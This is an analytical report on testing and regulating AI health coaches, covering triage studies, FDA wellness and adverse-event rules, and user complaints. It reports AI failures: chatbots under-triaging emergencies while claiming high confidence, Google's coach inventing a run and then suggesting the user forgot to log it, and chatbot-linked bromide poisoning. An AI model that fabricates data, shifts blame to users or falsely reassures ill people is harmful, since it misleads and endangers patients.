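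Every patient-style prose answer that counted as under-triage had received a C. For the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The four-letter scale has no option for a conditional plan like this. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this advice safe and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

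That is one physician's opinion against three in the original study. The plan also works only if the patient follows it, and a person with ketoacidosis may be too confused or ill to take a reading. "Go now" is a much simpler instruction. Still, the replication makes it hard to use 51.6% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in practice.

The study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. They could not test the product, which was unavailable in their region, and their cases did not test the suicide banner. In the original data, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the basic versions of the 60 cases, close to the six models' 81.8%. OpenAI released new models for free users in March and May, and the Mount Sinai team said it planned to test updated versions of the product.

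The researchers also tested an added instruction to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see a doctor. With it, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable answers in 90.0% of cases in a single run, the highest figure in the study. A few sentences in a system prompt may therefore change a coach's safety as much as a new model does, so a test of the model alone could miss the change.

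### How far wrong, and how sure

An under-triage rate measures how often a tool rates patients as less urgent than they are, but not by how much. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two patient-facing triage tools on 10,030 emergency cases, using a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. Of the 1,185 level 1 patients, the first tool under-triaged 67.1% and the second 85.1%. When the first tool under-triaged a patient, it was almost always by one level. It missed by two or more levels in 1.9% of these cases, compared with 45.1% for the second. This difference matters because a patient placed at level 2 is still considered urgent, while one placed at level 3 may wait for hours.

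*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that asking a model how confident it is would not help makers catch its mistakes. Researchers gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases and asked for a confidence rating each time. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in all 23, so a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a human would have caught none of these errors. The chatbots also reported high confidence in nearly all their other answers.

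### When members of the public use the model

OpenAI's objection implies that a real conversation should go better than a test question, because the model can get missing information through follow-up questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how people fare in practice. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

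When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a model.

The models had the relevant knowledge, but much of it didn't reach users in conversation. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* attributes this to both the users and the models. Users gave incomplete information or misread the first reply. The models sometimes fixed on a single term, or gave different answers to similar symptoms. For example, a written test case for a heart attack would include arm pain, but a man describing his own symptoms might mention only "bad heartburn since lunch" because he thinks he slept on his arm. A model that focuses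 on "heartburn" will then suggest an antacid.

This weakens OpenAI's objection considerably, because the participants could have the back-and-forth conversation that the company says is missing from the triage study. But all three models date from 2024, and OpenAI says its newer models ask more follow-up questions. Such questions could have saved the man with heartburn, but only another study with real people can show whether the newer models' questions help enough. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse than they did.

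Google has since tested an AI agent on a much wider group, in a national-scale study described in *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026). The agent interviews people about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. It is a research system, not Google Health Coach, but the study's approach suits coaches well because users describe their own symptoms.

### Long conversations

A model may respond well at first but badly later in a long conversation, after a user has argued with it or come to rely on it. OpenAI tests for this with simulated users, in which another model plays a person in difficulty and reacts to each reply, so every conversation takes a different course. The tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three.

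OpenAI made the conversations difficult on purpose, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. The scores also measure the share of individual replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, so a conversation with 39 safe replies and one that encourages self-harm would score 97.5%, even though that one reply may matter more than the rest to a person at risk. The share of conversations without any unsafe reply would be more useful.

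### Controlled trials

None of these tests can show that a coach makes people healthier, because that takes a trial comparing people who get the product with similar people who don't. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth ran such a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that composes its own replies, and published it in 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited for access.

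Among people with depression, average symptom scores fell by 6.1 points with the Therabot chatbot and 2.6 points without it. Anxiety scores fell by 2.3 points with Therabot and 0.1 points without it. Users spent an average of more than six hours with the chatbot.

The comparison group got nothing, so the trial cannot separate the effect of therapy from that of having something responsive to talk to. John Torous made this point to the FDA's advisers when he suggested comparing a chatbot with a chat about an unrelated subject. Therabot was also a research version, and staff monitored the conversations and could step in. The results may not apply to an unmonitored wellness app with a million users, even if it runs on the same model. With 106 people in the Therabot group, the trial was far too small to reveal rare harms.

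The Stanford insulin trial was smaller still, and its program did not use a large language model.

Google's work on an AI system for medical interviews is a better model for reaching a trial safely. The company first tested the system's diagnostic reasoning, then compared it with primary care doctors in conversations with actors playing patients. A small study at one medical center followed, with interruptions to the conversation as one measure of safety. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the next step. Google exposed more people to the system only after an earlier stage had given some reason to trust it, whereas a wellness coach can go from an internal test to the general public in a day.

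### What each method can detect

| Method | Can detect | Tends to miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Gaps in knowledge, and changes between versions | What users leave out or misunderstand | HealthBench (foundation models); ChatGPT Health triage study (released product) |
| Simulated users | Replies that get worse over a long conversation | Behavior that the simulation's designers did not imagine | OpenAI's mental health tests (foundation models) |
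| Real users | Misunderstandings on both sides | Effects on health, unless researchers follow people up | Oxford study (general models, not coaches) |
| Controlled trials | Whether people do better than a comparison group | Rare harms, and changes made after the trial | Therabot (research version) |

Asking a fixed set of questions is the cheapest method and the one a maker can repeat most often. Running a fixed set of emergency cases after an update might take an afternoon, whereas a trial takes months, and the coach may have changed twice by the end. But fixed questions would not have revealed the Oxford result, however many the researchers asked. A maker that can afford only two methods should probably run fixed questions before every update and a study with real users before the first release.

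Outsiders have fewer options. They can send a released coach invented cases, as the Mount Sinai team did, or recruit people to try it, but they cannot see what it tells its actual users. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when a coach's advice hurts someone, no record exists outside the company's systems and no independent researcher can measure the consequences.

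## What a coach may say when a user may be ill

A coach that recognizes a possible emergency still has to tell the user, and the FDA's wellness policy limits how a wellness product can do that. The product may suggest seeing a health professional, but only in restrained language. If the warning is blunter, the maker risks losing the policy's protection, and the FDA could then enforce its device requirements.

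### The conditions on health notifications

Under the January 2026 revision, a wellness product may notify a user that "evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful" when its outputs fall outside ranges appropriate for wellness use. The FDA attached four conditions. The notification must not:

- name a specific disease or medical condition
- describe the output as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic
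- include clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations
- provide ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease or condition

At the FDA's town hall, Aneesh Deoras applied these conditions to resting heart rate. Doctors commonly define tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rate, as more than 100 beats per minute. A wellness product may send its notice at that threshold, but the notice cannot include the number 100 or the word "tachycardia". Deoras's sample notice began with "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days", followed by an instruction to check with a doctor "if this is an unexpected result".

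The limits also cover colors and sounds that mark a reading as abnormal. However, a notice may include a number the user chose, or one based on typical values for that user or other users. A wristband can therefore notify someone that their heart rate passed 90, the threshold they set, but not that it passed the threshold doctors use.

### A fast heart rate with dizziness

Suppose a 58-year-old woman's resting heart rate is usually about 64 beats per minute. For three days her wristband has shown about 112, and since yesterday she has felt dizzy. She gets a notice, modelled on the FDA's sample, that her heart rate has been high and that she should check with her doctor if this is unexpected. She has had a cold, so she decides that the high rate is expected and does nothing.

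A clinician would probably ask whether she had fainted, had chest pain or felt short of breath, and whether she had started a new medicine. If she answered no to all of these, an adequate message might be: "Your resting heart rate has been about 112 for three days, up from your usual 64. Because you are also dizzy, get examined today. Call 911 if you faint, have chest pain or struggle to breathe."

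The table shows how the policy appears to treat the parts of that message, along with some others that a maker might consider.

| Part of the warning | Under the wellness policy |
|---|---|
| Her heart rate is about 112, compared with her usual 64 | Allowed |
| She should check with a doctor | Allowed |
| She should get examined today because she is dizzy | Unclear |
| She should call 911 if she faints or has chest pain | Unclear |
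| A resting rate above 100 is abnormal | Not allowed |
| She may have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm | Not allowed |
| A red banner marks the reading as abnormal | Not allowed |

The clinician's message names no disease and gives no clinical threshold, so most of it could probably appear in a wellness product. But the policy bans alerts that "recommend or require specific clinical action," and it is unclear whether "get examined today" counts. A cautious lawyer might cut the deadline and the instruction to call 911, the parts the woman needs most.

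The policy does not make the clearer message illegal. The maker could send it and defend its reading of the guidance, ask the FDA for advice, or seek clearance. But each option is more burdensome than sending the vague notice.

### What remains unclear about conversations

The notification conditions suit a wristband that sends a fixed message when a reading passes a threshold. Deoras said they could also apply to products without sensors, but the guidance does not explain how they apply to a conversation. If the woman types, "I'm dizzy and my heart is racing. Is this serious?", she is reporting symptoms. The product has not produced an output outside a wellness range, so the provision on notifications may not cover the coach's answer.

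The FDA could treat the coach's answer as part of the wristband's functionality, and then naming atrial fibrillation could disqualify the wristband as a wellness product. The maker could reply that answering questions about symptoms is a separate function, and rely on the FDA's non-enforcement policy for simple symptom checklists. Neither position is clearly right. State laws may require some chatbots to refer users in crisis to help, but those laws don't determine how the FDA would classify the answer.

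The coach's next replies could be even harder to classify. If the user asks what a normal resting heart rate is, the usual answer is 60 to 100 beats per minute. That is ordinary health information, but next to her own readings it also works as a clinical threshold. If the coach refused to answer, she might think nothing was wrong. If it asked the next morning whether she was still dizzy, as a good nurse would, it might be monitoring a condition.

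### The case for vague notices

Vague notices do have a purpose, because wearable sensors make mistakes. Suppose a million people wear a wristband, and 1,000 of them have a serious heart rhythm problem. If the wristband flags 90% of those people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it sends 900 correct notices and 19,980 false ones. Notices that named the disease would be wrong about 96% of the time and frighten thousands of healthy people.

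Vague wording can also limit false reassurance. If the wristband displayed the medical threshold of 100, a user with a reading of 97 might conclude that her heart was fine, even if the true figure was 110. Without that comparison, she has less reason to rely on the reading.

These are good reasons not to diagnose people from a wristband reading, but weaker reasons not to tell them how soon to get help. Changing the notice's wording would not change the number of false alarms in the example, and a sensor error would not explain the dizziness the woman reported.

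In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, technology journalist Boxall (2026) discusses Google's Blood Pressure Trends feature, which gives users a monthly report that may warn of high blood pressure. In the small print, Google describes the feature as "intended for general wellness and informational purposes only". Boxall argues that almost everything wearables and their AI assistants tell people amounts to advice to see a professional.

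Over one month, Boxall had several doctor and emergency room appointments and showed staff device data on breathing rate, heart rate variability and blood oxygen. Doctors, nurses and paramedics all said such devices weren't very reliable. They ran their own tests and found no problem. Boxall acknowledged that this was anecdotal, and that the data had at least prompted a check-up. The experience shows that vague advice to see a doctor can send someone to an appointment with data that the doctor won't use.

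### How often chatbots give disclaimers

Research on this subject often groups disclaimers about the chatbot's limits, such as that it is not a doctor, together with referrals, which tell the user to see a doctor. Disclaimers appear to have become rare, while referrals were still very common in 2025.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. It counted only explicit disclaimers, not advice to consult a physician. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

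The baseline is weak because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model also distributed its disclaimers oddly, including them in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 13.7% of answers about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety. Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

The disclaimer rate also depends on the task. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* examined how models interpret hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. Sharma and colleagues had found almost none in GPT-4o's answers about chest X-rays by late 2024.

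*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases. Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked a direct recommendation to see a professional.

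That is encouraging, but the models also sent many people to a doctor when they could have started with online advice. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 referred most low-urgency patients directly. If nearly every answer recommends a doctor, the recommendation alone does not help users tell a minor problem from an emergency. The study did not check whether the rest of the advice was correct, and the models it tested have since been replaced by their makers.

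### Whether disclaimers change what people do

In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people read medication questions to four simulated voice assistants, which gave answers that clinicians considered harmful. Some answers came with a spoken warning not to act on the advice without first talking to a physician. People who heard the warning were significantly more likely to say they would contact a health professional before acting on the advice.

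In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a less consistent result. They showed 115 people 15 chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain, rashes and fever in a child. When the answer had a disclaimer, about 50% to 89% said they would seek a second opinion, compared with about 41% to 88% when it didn't.

The content of the advice seemed to matter more. Trust was about two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was wrong, but people did not always notice the mistake. In one conversation, someone had a headache with visual disturbance, and the chatbot answered, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." The researchers had classed this answer as inaccurate, but 35.7% of participants thought it was accurate.

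Neither study settles the question, because both recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. Denecke and Gabarron also did not vary disclaimers independently of accuracy and tone, so they could not isolate the effect of disclaimers. The results may differ partly because Bickmore and colleagues' message told people what to do next, whereas some of the later study's disclaimers only described the chatbot's limits. An instruction may well work better than a statement that the coach isn't a doctor, but neither study compared the two.

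### Adding "talk to your doctor"

A referral also does little good when the rest of the answer makes the illness sound minor. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed two of GPT-4o's answers to people with headaches. One person was told that it might be a migraine or tension headache and to rest in a dark room, with a suggestion at the end to see a professional if symptoms persisted or worsened. The other, who mentioned a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck, was told to go to the emergency room. If the first person had the same illness, the suggestion to see a professional would have come too late to help.

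The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices addresses this problem by proposing to judge risk partly by how strongly an output directs someone to act. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words like "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. But Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes this as a question the agency is still considering.

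Suppose the coach tells the woman with the fast heart rate, "This looks like stress. Skip coffee, rest for a few days, and talk to your doctor if you are worried." The coach mentions a doctor but still advises her to wait, which could be dangerous if she is ill. A regulator that checked only whether the coach mentioned a doctor would miss this danger.

The same reasoning applies to good warnings. The FDA's paper treats a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care as directing action, which generally carries more risk than giving information. That is reasonable, because software that can send people to the emergency room can also wrongly keep them at home. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices. A wellness maker can still avoid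 scrutiny by keeping its warnings vague. The FDA could reduce the incentive to do so by stating that an instruction to seek urgent care does not, by itself, take a product outside the wellness policy.

### What a test of escalation would have to measure

Escalation is a coach's advice to seek human or emergency care. The FDA's paper treats both too little and too much of it as harmful. A test must therefore do more than count referrals, because a coach that sent everyone to a doctor would get a perfect score. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the proposed tests would also measure how long a coach takes to escalate as symptoms develop and whether it avoids giving too much reassurance.

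For a wellness coach, the test would also have to measure whether restrained wording still gets people to act in time. Researchers could randomly show people either the FDA's sample notice or the clinician's message. They would ask half of each group to imagine having a fast heart rate and dizziness, and the other half to imagine a slightly raised heart rate after a poor night's sleep, then ask everyone how soon they would seek care. A good message would lead more of the people imagining dizziness to say they would seek care that day, without leading many of those imagining poor sleep to say the same.

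That experiment would test the wording, but not whether the coach chooses the right message in conversation. Testing that would require people to describe the symptoms in their own words. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the Oxford study, recommends such testing before public release, because even tests with simulated patients did not predict the failures it found.

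Some test cases should include a faulty sensor. If the wristband shows a heart rate of 72 while a user reports a racing heart and dizziness, the coach should ask about the symptoms and not reassure her because of the reading.

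## How harm is reported after release

Tests before release cover only a tiny share of the conversations a coach will have, so some failures will first appear when a user gets hurt. Suppose the 58-year-old woman with the fast heart rate and dizziness asks her coach about them and gets the bad answer, that it looks like stress and she should rest for a few days. She rests, and two days later she has a stroke caused by atrial fibrillation and permanently loses some use of her left hand. Her daughter finds the conversation on her phone and emails the company.

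What the company must do with that email depends on whether the coach is a device that the FDA actively oversees.

### The email reaches a device maker

If the coach is such a device, the email is a complaint under the FDA's quality rules. eCFR's *Control of records* requires the maker to record how it reviewed, evaluated and investigated any complaint about a possible failure to meet specifications. A maker that has already investigated a similar complaint can skip a new investigation if it documents why. Skipping one is sensible for a cracked wristband but riskier for a language model, because two complaints about "wrong advice" may have unrelated causes.

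The email also starts a deadline under the device reporting rule. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the maker has 30 calendar days to report once it has information "from any source" that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), the company is aware of such an event as soon as any employee is. If a support agent opens the email on March 2, the report is due by April 1, even if the agent tells nobody for two weeks. The woman's stroke clearly qualifies as a serious injury, which is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs treatment to prevent such impairment or damage.

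The deadline shortens to five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has requested such reports in writing. The shorter deadline might apply if engineers found that, since a recent update, the coach was telling many dizzy users to rest.

The maker must also investigate the cause. It has to ask the daughter for missing details, test the product, and send the FDA a supplement if it learns more later. It does not have to report if a doctor, nurse or other qualified person could reasonably conclude that the coach did not contribute to the stroke. That person may well work for the company, but the company must keep the reasoning on file, where FDA staff can read and copy it. Filing a report is not an admission of fault, so the maker can still deny that its coach did any harm.

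The hospital that treated the woman probably has no duty to report, because the rule's requirements for hospitals concern devices used at the hospital, and she used the coach at home. Doctors' offices have no duty either. Her doctor or daughter can send the FDA a voluntary report, but only if they connect the stroke with the conversation. The company might never have had anything to report if the daughter hadn't looked at the phone.

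### When nobody can reproduce the answer

The company's engineers now enter the woman's messages into the coach 200 times, and every time it tells her to see a doctor that day. This does not show that the original answer was a fluke. If the coach gives the bad answer once in 500 tries, there is a 67% chance that it won't appear in 200 tries. The engineers would need about 1,500 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Their test may also differ from her original conversation, because the model, its instructions, its notes about her or her heart data could have changed since.

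The rule defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim in the labelling. If the maker claims there that the coach recognizes urgent symptoms, an answer that misses one is a malfunction. But if the claim is that the coach recognizes 95% of them, the maker could argue that one miss is within the specification. StarFish Medical, a device engineering firm, similarly says that one failure may not indicate a malfunction in a diagnostic AI product that is supposed to be right 90% of the time, and that the problem may appear only across many cases.

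The maker must still report the stroke despite that argument. A device "caused or contributed" to an injury if it was or may have been a factor, and the definition includes inadequate design, poor labelling and user error. The stroke is therefore reportable even if the model worked to specification or the woman described her symptoms badly. The maker doesn't have to reproduce the answer first, because a saved copy of the conversation suggests that the coach may have contributed.

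The definition of malfunction matters much more for near misses. If a neighbor had taken the woman to the hospital in time, the maker would have had to report the incident only if the coach had malfunctioned and a repeat of the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The likelihood of harm is judged on the assumption that the malfunction does happen again, so an error that occurs once in 500 tries can qualify. But a company that cannot reproduce the answer may decide that there was no malfunction, in which case the FDA would not receive a report.

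FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) lists several risks of these devices, including made-up content, missing medical information and a gradual loss of accuracy. An investigator can find made-up content in a single conversation, but has to compare many conversations over time to detect a gradual loss of accuracy, which no individual user is likely to complain about.

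### The public database and recalls

If the company reports the stroke, the FDA removes trade secrets and personal details from the report and adds it to MAUDE, its public database of device reports. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* states that the agency receives more than two million reports a year and that the data will become available in a newer system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, in 2026.

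Each entry in FDA's MAUDE database records a suspected problem. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* warns that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, late, unverified or biased, and that they cannot be used to determine how common a problem is. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* also states that the data are not meant for evaluating rates of harm.

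The company will probably also want to fix the coach, perhaps by adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to treat dizziness with a fast heart rate as urgent. eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals* requires a maker that corrects a device to reduce a health risk to tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting, unless it has already reported the correction under the device reporting rule. The maker must list any injuries and the number of devices affected. The FDA may classify the correction as a recall, even if users see only an app update.

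A separate provision in the eCFR exempts changes that improve a device's quality without reducing a health risk. With an AI health coach, these changes are easy to confuse with safety corrections. The company could describe the same new sentence as a safety correction or as "better answers about symptoms", and an outsider who saw only the release notes could not tell which description was right.

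### How well the system captures failures of AI devices

Researchers have examined MAUDE reports about AI devices several times, mostly with discouraging results. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 were potentially related to the AI. Another 148, about a third of the 429, did not contain enough information to tell.

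*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on roughly 950 AI devices and found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. The other devices may have been very safe, or people may not have recognized or reported their failures. The paper concluded that the existing system is insufficient to assess the safety of AI devices.

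In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analyzed 266 reported events involving devices that use machine learning. Problems with how people used the device made up only 7% of the events, but they were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. Members of the public use AI health coaches without training, so misunderstandings could easily make up a larger share of the problems with coaches.

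Most AI devices in these studies analyzed images, signals or laboratory samples, so the studies provide little evidence of how the reporting system would handle harm from a conversation. Such harm usually leaves no faulty part to examine or second reading to compare.

### The same answer from a wellness coach

If the company offers the coach as a wellness product, the daughter's email goes to customer support and may go no further. The FDA does not hold such products to the device reporting rule, so unless state law requires otherwise, the company can decide whether to investigate, save the conversation, or tell anyone.

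The FDA could still decide that this coach was never a low-risk wellness product, for example because it had interpreted symptoms, in which case the reporting duty would have applied all along. But the agency would first have to hear about the stroke, and the company would have had no reason to think it had to report the stroke.

The daughter can also send a voluntary report to the FDA, post on a forum, contact a journalist or hire a lawyer. The woman's doctors could publish a case report, but journals prefer unusual cases, and a stroke after bad advice looks like any other stroke. A lawsuit is a better way to get evidence, because a court can order the company to hand over the conversation and its internal records. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a confidential settlement may keep the evidence from the public.

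### What the complaints about Google's coach show

Complaints about Google Health Coach in 2026 reached the public through journalists and forums. In May, before the general release, Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) described what happened to Will Sattelberg, a reviewer at the technology site 9to5Google. The coach correctly described his sleep and a workout from the day before, but it added a 5-mile run he had never taken. When he objected, it said it had made up the run, then suggested that he might have forgotten to record one. According to Sattelberg's account, which OSnews quoted, the run stayed on his home screen even after the correction.

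In June, *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) reported that users were complaining of "unhinged" fitness advice. By August, TechRadar had collected complaints that the app logged folding laundry as swimming and recorded sleep while a user's tracker was off their wrist. Later complaints were about food. One user, quoted in TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’*, called the food log "so inaccurate it's almost dangerous" because it greatly overestimated the calories in eggs and underestimated those in Greek yogurt.

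Google responded to the early complaints in late May with a long list of fixes, which Android Authority's *Google reveals massive list of fixes and new features* (2026) printed in full. It promised to label runs correctly, stop overstating the calories Pixel Watch users burned, and make the coach ask users for clarification more often. It also promised better memory for instructions such as "Stop mentioning…" and a better balance between "positivity and objectivity". No item specifically mentions made-up workouts. In August, Google added an option to hide the coach, as TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reported. TechRadar had also asked Google about made-up workouts but had received no reply when it published its August story.

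Sattelberg's report is good evidence that the coach invented a run at least once, because he is a named reviewer who checked the claim against his own account. The forum posts are weaker evidence, because nobody verified them and people with a working app have little reason to post. They also describe different kinds of faults, some of which may not involve the language model. Mistaking laundry for swimming may be an error in the software that recognizes movements, and wrong calorie counts may come from the food database.

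None of these complaints describes an injury. Even if the coach were a device under active oversight, Google probably would not have had to report most of them to the FDA, because another imaginary run is unlikely to seriously injure anyone. Google would have had to record and evaluate any complaint suggesting that the coach had failed to meet its specifications, and an inspector could have read the records. Food errors could be more serious. TechRadar pointed out that they might matter to someone with an allergy or strict dietary limits, and a wrong carbohydrate count could mislead a person who uses it to choose an insulin dose.

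### What the bromide case shows

The best-known published injury involves a general chatbot, not a dedicated health coach. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, then became increasingly paranoid and began to hallucinate. His blood bromide was 1,700 milligrams per liter, against a normal range of 0.9 to 7.3. He spent three weeks in the hospital and recovered.

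The laboratory result and the patient's recovery leave little doubt that he was poisoned. The chatbot's role is much less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation. He may have asked about replacing chloride in general and received an answer that made sense for cleaning but not for cooking. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Their test shows that the model could give such an answer, but it doesn't establish what the patient was told.

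If ChatGPT had been a device under active oversight, this uncertainty would not have excused OpenAI from reporting, since the rule covers injuries to which a device "may have" contributed. OpenAI would also have had to investigate, and it was the only party likely to have a copy of the conversation. Instead, the public learned of the case because the patient mentioned ChatGPT and three doctors wrote about it. The case shows that this kind of harm is possible, but not how often it happens or whether newer models would make the same mistake.

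### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

Consumers can report harm from consumer products on the Consumer Product Safety Commission's public website, and companies must tell the agency promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. In 2022 the agency announced a recall of Fitbit's Ionic watch because the battery could overheat and burn the wearer. In 2025 Fitbit agreed to pay $12.25 million over claims that it had not reported the problem promptly.

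The Consumer Product Safety Act covers a battery burn much more clearly than a stroke that follows bad advice. The act defines a consumer product as an "article", which clearly includes a watch, but it is less clear whether that includes an app or an answer composed by software on a company's servers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission would have a better argument if the company sold the coach as part of a wristband, but it would still have to show that bad advice is a product defect.

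The division of work between the two agencies adds to the uncertainty, because the commission's authority generally does not cover medical devices. In its wellness policy, the FDA wrote that it may consult the commission about which of them is responsible for a product, and that both may have authority over certain devices under other laws. But the FDA does not intend to check whether a low-risk wellness product is a device, so it may remain unclear which agency is responsible until someone is hurt, and possibly afterwards.

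### AI incident databases

Several organizations collect reports of harm from AI regardless of a product's legal status. The AI Incident Database takes public submissions, and its editors review them. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news stories and uses AI to summarize and classify them.

Sattelberg's imaginary run has an entry in the monitor, OECD's *Google AI Health Coach Fabricates Fitness Data, Undermining Trust* (2026). The AI-generated explanation classifies it as an "AI Incident", meaning that harm occurred, on the grounds that false information misled the user and made a paid service less valuable. It lists the harms as economic, psychological and reputational. The entry gives the length of the run as 8.4 kilometers, but Android Authority's story gives it as 5 miles, or about 8.0 kilometers. The difference may come from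 rounding, but checking this would require the original article.

These databases are useful for finding examples and noticing new kinds of failure. However, their operators cannot make a company hand over a conversation, and the OECD's monitor misses anything the press has not covered. The woman's stroke will not get an entry unless her daughter finds a journalist, whereas a reviewer's imaginary run gets one because a famous company was about to launch a product.

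### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Even a complete list of reports would not show which coach is more dangerous without data on how many people use each one and how often. The figures below are invented.

| One year of use | Coach A | Coach B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious harm | 60 | 6 |
| Users | 5 million | 50,000 |
| Conversations | 500 million | 2 million |
| Reports per million users | 12 | 120 |
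| Reports per million conversations | 0.12 | 3 |

Coach A has ten times as many reports as Coach B, but Coach B has ten times as many per user and 25 times as many per conversation. Comparing only the total number of reports would wrongly suggest that Coach A is the more harmful product.

The corrected figures could also be misleading, because not everyone reports harm. Suppose people report 1% of the serious harm from Coach A and 25% of the harm from Coach B, whose users belong to a small and active forum. The true numbers would be 6,000 and 24 cases, or 12 per million conversations for both. Some of the people in those reports would also have fallen ill whatever the coach told them, so a fair comparison requires data on how often strokes occur in similar people who don't use a coach.

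The public rarely has these numbers. Android Authority reported that more than 500,000 people tried Google's coach in its public preview and sent over a million pieces of feedback. That total does not separate errors from praise and requests, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. With that many users, one poisoning is little evidence of the average risk, but even a very rare error could reach many people.

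The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers monitoring after release. A maker can count the conversations people have with its product, which would give a much better denominator than the number of users, and search them for words like "dizzy" or "chest pain". But the maker would still not know what happened to people afterwards. The woman who had the stroke stopped using the app, and in the company's data she would look like any other customer who had lost interest.

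## How Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia draw the line

Suppose the company whose coach told a dizzy woman to rest now wants to sell it abroad. The coach reads heart rate, sleep and steps from a wristband, suggests bedtimes and walks, and answers questions about symptoms, including their possible causes and how soon to see a doctor. Like the FDA, regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia start from the product's purpose. They differ in how they establish that purpose and in what the company must do once the coach is considered a device.

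### The maker's stated purpose in the EU

The EU's main medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulation's introductory text excludes general-purpose software, even when it is used in a hospital, and "software intended for life-style and well-being purposes".

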